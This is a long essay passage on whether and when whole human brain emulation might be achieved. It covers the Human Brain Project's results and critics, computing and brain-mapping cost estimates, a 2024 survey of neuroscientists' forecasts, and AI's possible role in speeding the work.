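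Markram later told the journalist Ed Yong that he had never intended the simulation to do much, and that he had wanted a test bed where scientists could test hypotheses without experimenting on animals. In Yong's Atlantic article (2019), the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay calls this circular, because researchers would need very advanced ideas about the brain before they could build a simulation good enough to test those ideas.

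Defenders of the project compared it to the Human Genome Project, which many biologists had also opposed at first. Markram told Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) that scientists had feared the genome project would take money from other experiments, yet molecular biologists were now "the best funded scientists in the world". Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological obstacles. Sequencing a genome is finished when all its letters have been read, but nobody had said what would count as a finished simulation of a brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had criticised the Blue Brain Project on the same ground in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. A wiring diagram has a much clearer end point, as a genome does, which may be one reason mapping has since made steadier progress than simulation.

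The complaint about hypotheses matters less for emulation than for neuroscience, because a copy that could recall the original person's childhood would be a success even if nobody understood how it did so. Its makers would still need a way to tell whether they had succeeded, and the "imitation game" that the Brain Preservation Foundation cited against Miller is useful for that.

Koch and Buice (2015), writing in the journal Cell, proposed judging the rat model by adapting Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers. In their version, an observer has to tell the model's output from that of real tissue.

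How much a pass would prove depends on what the experimenter is allowed to do. A model might respond correctly to a brief pulse but fail if the experimenter added a drug or tested for learning the next day. Bownds (2015), in a blog post on the proposal, doubted the rat model for this reason, since real neurons constantly grow and retract their connections. The game would also have to be stricter for an emulation. A simulation only has to pass for rat cortex in general, but an emulation of one rat would have to match that rat's responses more closely than those of its littermates, which a model built from pooled data cannot do.

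### What the project delivered

The project closed in September 2023. It had received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, and had not simulated a human brain. Its new leaders had restored cognitive neuroscience and put more effort into shared tools. Its results included an atlas of more than 200 human brain areas and EBRAINS, an online platform of data and software that had about 8,500 returning users by the end. Researchers also built a detailed model of one part of the human hippocampus, with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain".

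Pipa and colleagues are far more positive, and count simulation among the project's most successful activities. Even so, they write that work linking the microscopic scale to behaviour is "still in its early phase", and that simulating large models cell by cell takes more computing power than most researchers can get. Much of the success they describe came from a less computationally demanding approach, in which a model represents the combined activity of large populations of neurons. Researchers can fit such a model to scans of one patient's brain, and a French trial with 356 participants was set up to test whether this helps surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. An emulation would need to be a detailed model of a particular person's brain, but the project's detailed models did not represent any particular person, and its models of individual patients were coarse.

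The 4.2-million-neuron rat model seems to have gained little from size alone. The eLife reviewers of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, the companion paper on the model's behaviour, found the results solid but thought that a much smaller portion of the model would probably have produced them. One reviewer pointed out that only one figure dealt with simulations of the whole model, and called the work "relatively incremental progress" on the 2015 paper. The same reviewer noticed that some levels of background input seemed to drive the network into synchronised bursts resembling epilepsy.

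The modellers replied that nobody had known whether so large a network would settle into stable activity. Their main aim had been to give other scientists a well-tested resource, and the reviewers agreed that it was valuable. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons as their network.

### What the failure counts against

The outcome discredits Markram's ten-year promise and the idea that the main thing missing was bigger computers. It also counts against trying to emulate a brain by assembling simulated tissue from pooled and averaged data. That method can produce a useful model of typical cortex, but averaging discards the differences between individual brains, which more computing power cannot recover.

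Nobody in the project tried to scan a single brain and copy it neuron by neuron, so its failure can't show that this is impossible. Most of the critics never claimed that it was. Science|Business summarised their view as being that results were "many decades and experiments away", which is arguably sooner than Miller's centuries. Lindsay said that simulating a brain should be possible once neuroscience is "finished", but she doubted that a simulation could come first and help to finish it. Her point gives Miller some support, because large sums and powerful computers had not made up for ignorance of how the brain's parts work.

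The Human Brain Project's outcome also weakened the optimists' case, because the Brain Preservation Foundation had cited the project's funding in its reply to Miller. The mediators' report had come out seven months before that reply, and the project eventually received only about three-fifths of the promised billion. The foundation's other example, the American BRAIN Initiative, has proved stronger. It paid for new ways of measuring and recording from brains, and Mineault judges that tools for collecting data were far more successful over the decade than the European project's simulations.

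## How each doubt changes the estimated date

The failure of Markram's ten-year forecast leaves open how long emulation will take. A doubt can push the date back in three ways. An emulation may need more computing power than its supporters assume. It may need measurements that are slow, expensive or not yet possible. Or researchers may lack the theory to turn their measurements into a working model. Computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades, so it is easy to estimate how many years a need for more of it would add. Measurement has a shorter and more uneven record of progress, and theory has no trend to extrapolate.

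### More computing

In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list eleven levels of detail at which someone might emulate a brain. For most of them, they estimate how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to run as fast as a human brain. A network of simple spiking neurons needs about 10¹⁸. Tracking the states of protein complexes, which is closer to the detail Miller had in mind, needs about 10²⁷. They reach the second figure by dividing the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments, each with 1,000 kinds of protein in 10 possible states, and allowing 1,000 operations per state at each of 10,000 time steps a second.

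Suppose that a supporter has planned for spiking neurons and a sceptic proves that protein states matter. The extra wait is

delay = log₂(ratio of computing needs) × doubling time.

The ratio is 10⁹, or about 30 doublings. Sandberg and Bostrom found that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years on the most favourable trend and every 6.4 years on the least, which means that it doubled every 1.1 or 1.9 years. At those rates the sceptic's point costs 33 or 57 years. If hardware progress slows and a doubling takes 2.5 years, it costs 75. The same formula gives these delays for other levels in the roadmap:

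| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Extra years, doubling every 1.1 years | Extra years, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| Ion channels and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 15 | 33 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 26 | 58 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 33 | 75 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 44 | 100 |
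| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 91 | 208 |

Computing alone therefore adds decades in most cases. It would add two centuries only if an emulation had to follow single molecules and computing improved at the slower rate, or if each doubling of computing power took nearly seven years. Few people at the workshop expected an emulation to need molecular detail that fine. In an informal poll, most chose a level between spiking neurons and small molecules, and two thought the states or positions of protein complexes might be necessary, at least at first. Anyone who believes emulation is centuries away must usually rely on doubts about measurement or theory.

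Sandberg and Bostrom call these rough figures "quite debatable". Their inputs for spiking neurons actually multiply out to 10¹⁹ if every connection counts, though an error of that size moves an estimated date by only about five years. Koene, who took part in the workshop, said in *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (Muehlhauser 2014) that it would be "problematic" to base questions about emulation largely on the workshop's report.

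One of the roadmap's dates has already turned out too early. On the faster trend, a computer able to run a human brain's worth of spiking neurons would have cost $1 million by 2019. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, estimates that even with the simplest possible neurons, the computer would need about 20,000 GPUs, the processors that also run AI models. Each GPU would have to cost $50 to fit the roadmap's budget, so the slower doubling times look like the safer guide.

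If hardware stopped improving, the formula would give no date, and whether emulation was practical would depend on the level of detail. An emulation using spiking neurons would still be achievable. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion of them on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of natural speed, although they extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses. But a machine just able to run the spiking version in real time would need 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to compute one second of the protein version.

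### Harder measurement

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. As Schons reports, the trust put imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total. The project could take 17 years.

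Proofreading has since become much cheaper. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It scores each possible join between two fragments by whether the result has the shape of a real neuron. Schons says that this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would bring Wellcome's figure down to roughly $90–260 million. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that software can follow it more easily. Expansion microscopy has also become sharp enough to trace neurons.

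With all three, Schons thinks a mouse map might take about five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. He multiplies by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one.

The cost of mapping each neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on small animals, halving roughly every 5.3 years. A human map for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron, or another 13 halvings. At that rate, this would take 70 years, until around 2095, or longer if human neurons remain harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, projects a much faster fall, to about $1 per neuron by 2030. A human map would then cost $86 billion, which is more than anyone is likely to pay soon but comparable to the cost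 of the largest public projects.

Recording molecular detail would multiply the work of imaging a brain. With expansion microscopy, researchers can label particular proteins, but only a few at a time. Suppose that each pass shows five proteins and an emulation needs a hundred. Researchers would then have to stain and image the tissue twenty times. If costs rose in proportion, the estimated date would be about 23 years later, given the same halving time. This calculation assumes that a label exists for every protein that matters and that the tissue survives all twenty rounds.

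Recording activity in a living brain is a harder problem. The best optical methods sample about a million cells 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, about 860,000 times the current rate. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that rate closing the gap would take 85 years. This extrapolation is unreliable, though, because light does not penetrate deep into the brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons, and fewer than a third when the worm can crawl freely, because it twists faster than the software can track. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect work on large brains to depend on inference from structure and molecules.

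### Missing theory

Researchers disagree about how much theory an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that its builders could reproduce intelligent behaviour from a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes, without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. This makes the task much smaller, but it assumes what their roadmap calls scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, a summary of the finer processes is good enough. For example, a program that emulates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in the computer's chips because only the ones and zeros matter. Turbulent water has no such level, because nobody can predict its large movements without following the small ones.

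Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain were like turbulence in this way, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Most of the other doubts only push back the estimated date. The brain's noise is some evidence that a suitable level exists, but it does not show which level that is.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting structural, molecular and activity data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing how much a model can leave out before it fails. Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could come within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If it does, the remaining theoretical work may mostly involve repeating the process on mammalian cells. If models still fail when researchers have nearly complete data, the delay could be very long, and past rates of progress would not help anyone estimate it. This possibility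 is the most defensible basis for a forecast of centuries, although a forecast based on it would also be the hardest to check.

### What 312 neuroscientists expected

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed two groups of neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The first group had published on the physical basis of memory, and 33 of them responded (12.1%). The second was drawn from the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 responded (7.3%). Of these 312 respondents, 230 finished the questionnaire.

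The survey asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey's dates for human brain emulation are approximate because respondents had to choose from every tenth year between 2025 and 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 or "Never". Anyone who expected success between about 2110 and 2137 would have rounded to 2125. Someone who expected it in 2400 could pick only 2200 or "Never", so the answers can't be used to distinguish Miller's "centuries" from much longer estimates. Still, only about 10% of respondents thought the chance of ever emulating a human brain was below one in ten.

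In the survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed that the structural basis of long-term memories consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular details. Yet when asked what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain, a majority included the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible if "primarily" leaves room for exceptions, but respondents showed little agreement about the level of detail needed. The only features a majority ruled out were those at the atomic scale or smaller.

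Respondents also estimated the probability that someone could in theory use an animal's brain, preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median was 40% if researchers had only general knowledge of the species' cells, and 62% if they had also recorded from the same animal's brain cells. The difference suggests that many respondents doubted whether structure would reveal everything that varies between individuals. For the easier task of decoding at least some memories, the median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have held a view near the median. The median was 30% among memory researchers and 50% in the conference group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

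The authors have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, all three have published on preserving brains, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. These ties are a reason to read the preservation questions carefully, since those questions asked respondents to assume a technically perfect procedure. The ties matter less for the dates, because the invitation described only a survey about the neuroscience of memory, which gave enthusiasts for emulation no special reason to respond. The low response rates are a bigger worry, as is the respondents' expertise, since knowing how synapses work does not make someone good at predicting technology a century ahead.

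### Dates from individual scientists

Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is more pessimistic than the survey's median respondent. In Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), he writes that he fully expects mind uploading to happen one day, but would be "shocked" if it worked within 100 years. The median respondent gave that about even odds. Rahnev thinks it might happen in 200 years. He adds the extra century mostly because of gaps in theory, since he thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades. He points out that each neuron constantly adjusts how it works, that nobody knows how detailed a simulation must be, and that science is very far from explaining how groups of neurons produce thoughts.

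Hayworth, who disagrees with the doubters, predicted in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) that uploading would probably be commonplace by 2110 and that preserved people might wake "as soon as 2100". He was more cautious in his 2015 reply to Hendricks, where he suggested that a structural map may be enough given what neuroscience should know "by the year 2100 or 2200".

In *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading*, Hayworth (2015) wrote that uploading "may take centuries to realize". He estimated that about 3,000 of the fastest electron microscopes would need ten years to image one human brain, and said that anyone promising widespread uploading within a few decades was "either mistaken or lying".

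The best-known defender of emulation gives a range of roughly 2100 to 2200, and the median neuroscientist in the survey gives even odds by 2125 and 90% by 2200. Even Rahnev's 200 years ends only a few decades after that. These dates are much closer together than the talk of "thousands or even millions of years" on one side and a cure for death on the other would suggest. The two sides disagree mainly about whether preserving brains now is worthwhile.

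Schons, the outlier, suggests the late 2040s for a first human model, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. The model would be less than a whole brain emulation, because he expects the first ones to combine data from many people and to lack any individual's memories and personality. He considers copying a whole identity even more speculative.

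### Whether AI could bring the date forward

Rahnev expected "spectacular improvements" in AI over the coming decades and still gave his long estimate. Schons, writing in 2026, expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply along a chain of dozens of steps, each of which can fail. Fixing and staining tissue take as long as the chemistry requires, and much of the skill comes from years in a laboratory.

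In the Wellcome estimate, the mouse project takes 17 years, including five years of imaging. Even if AI had cut the time for everything except imaging to zero, the project would have gone only 3.4 times as fast. Buying more microscopes could shorten the imaging too, but that depends more on money than on intelligence.

So far, AI has helped most with analyzing measurements, as PATHFINDER shows. It could also reduce the need for computing by finding simpler models that behave like detailed ones, although computing was never the longest delay. Its effect on theory is the hardest to predict and could be the largest. A program might learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, but it would need many examples of neurons that had been both recorded and scanned, and these are rare. One team has recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then imaged the same animal's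 brain, in a project that has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. AI could choose better experiments and use robots to run many at once, but an experiment on how a synapse changes over a month would still take a month.
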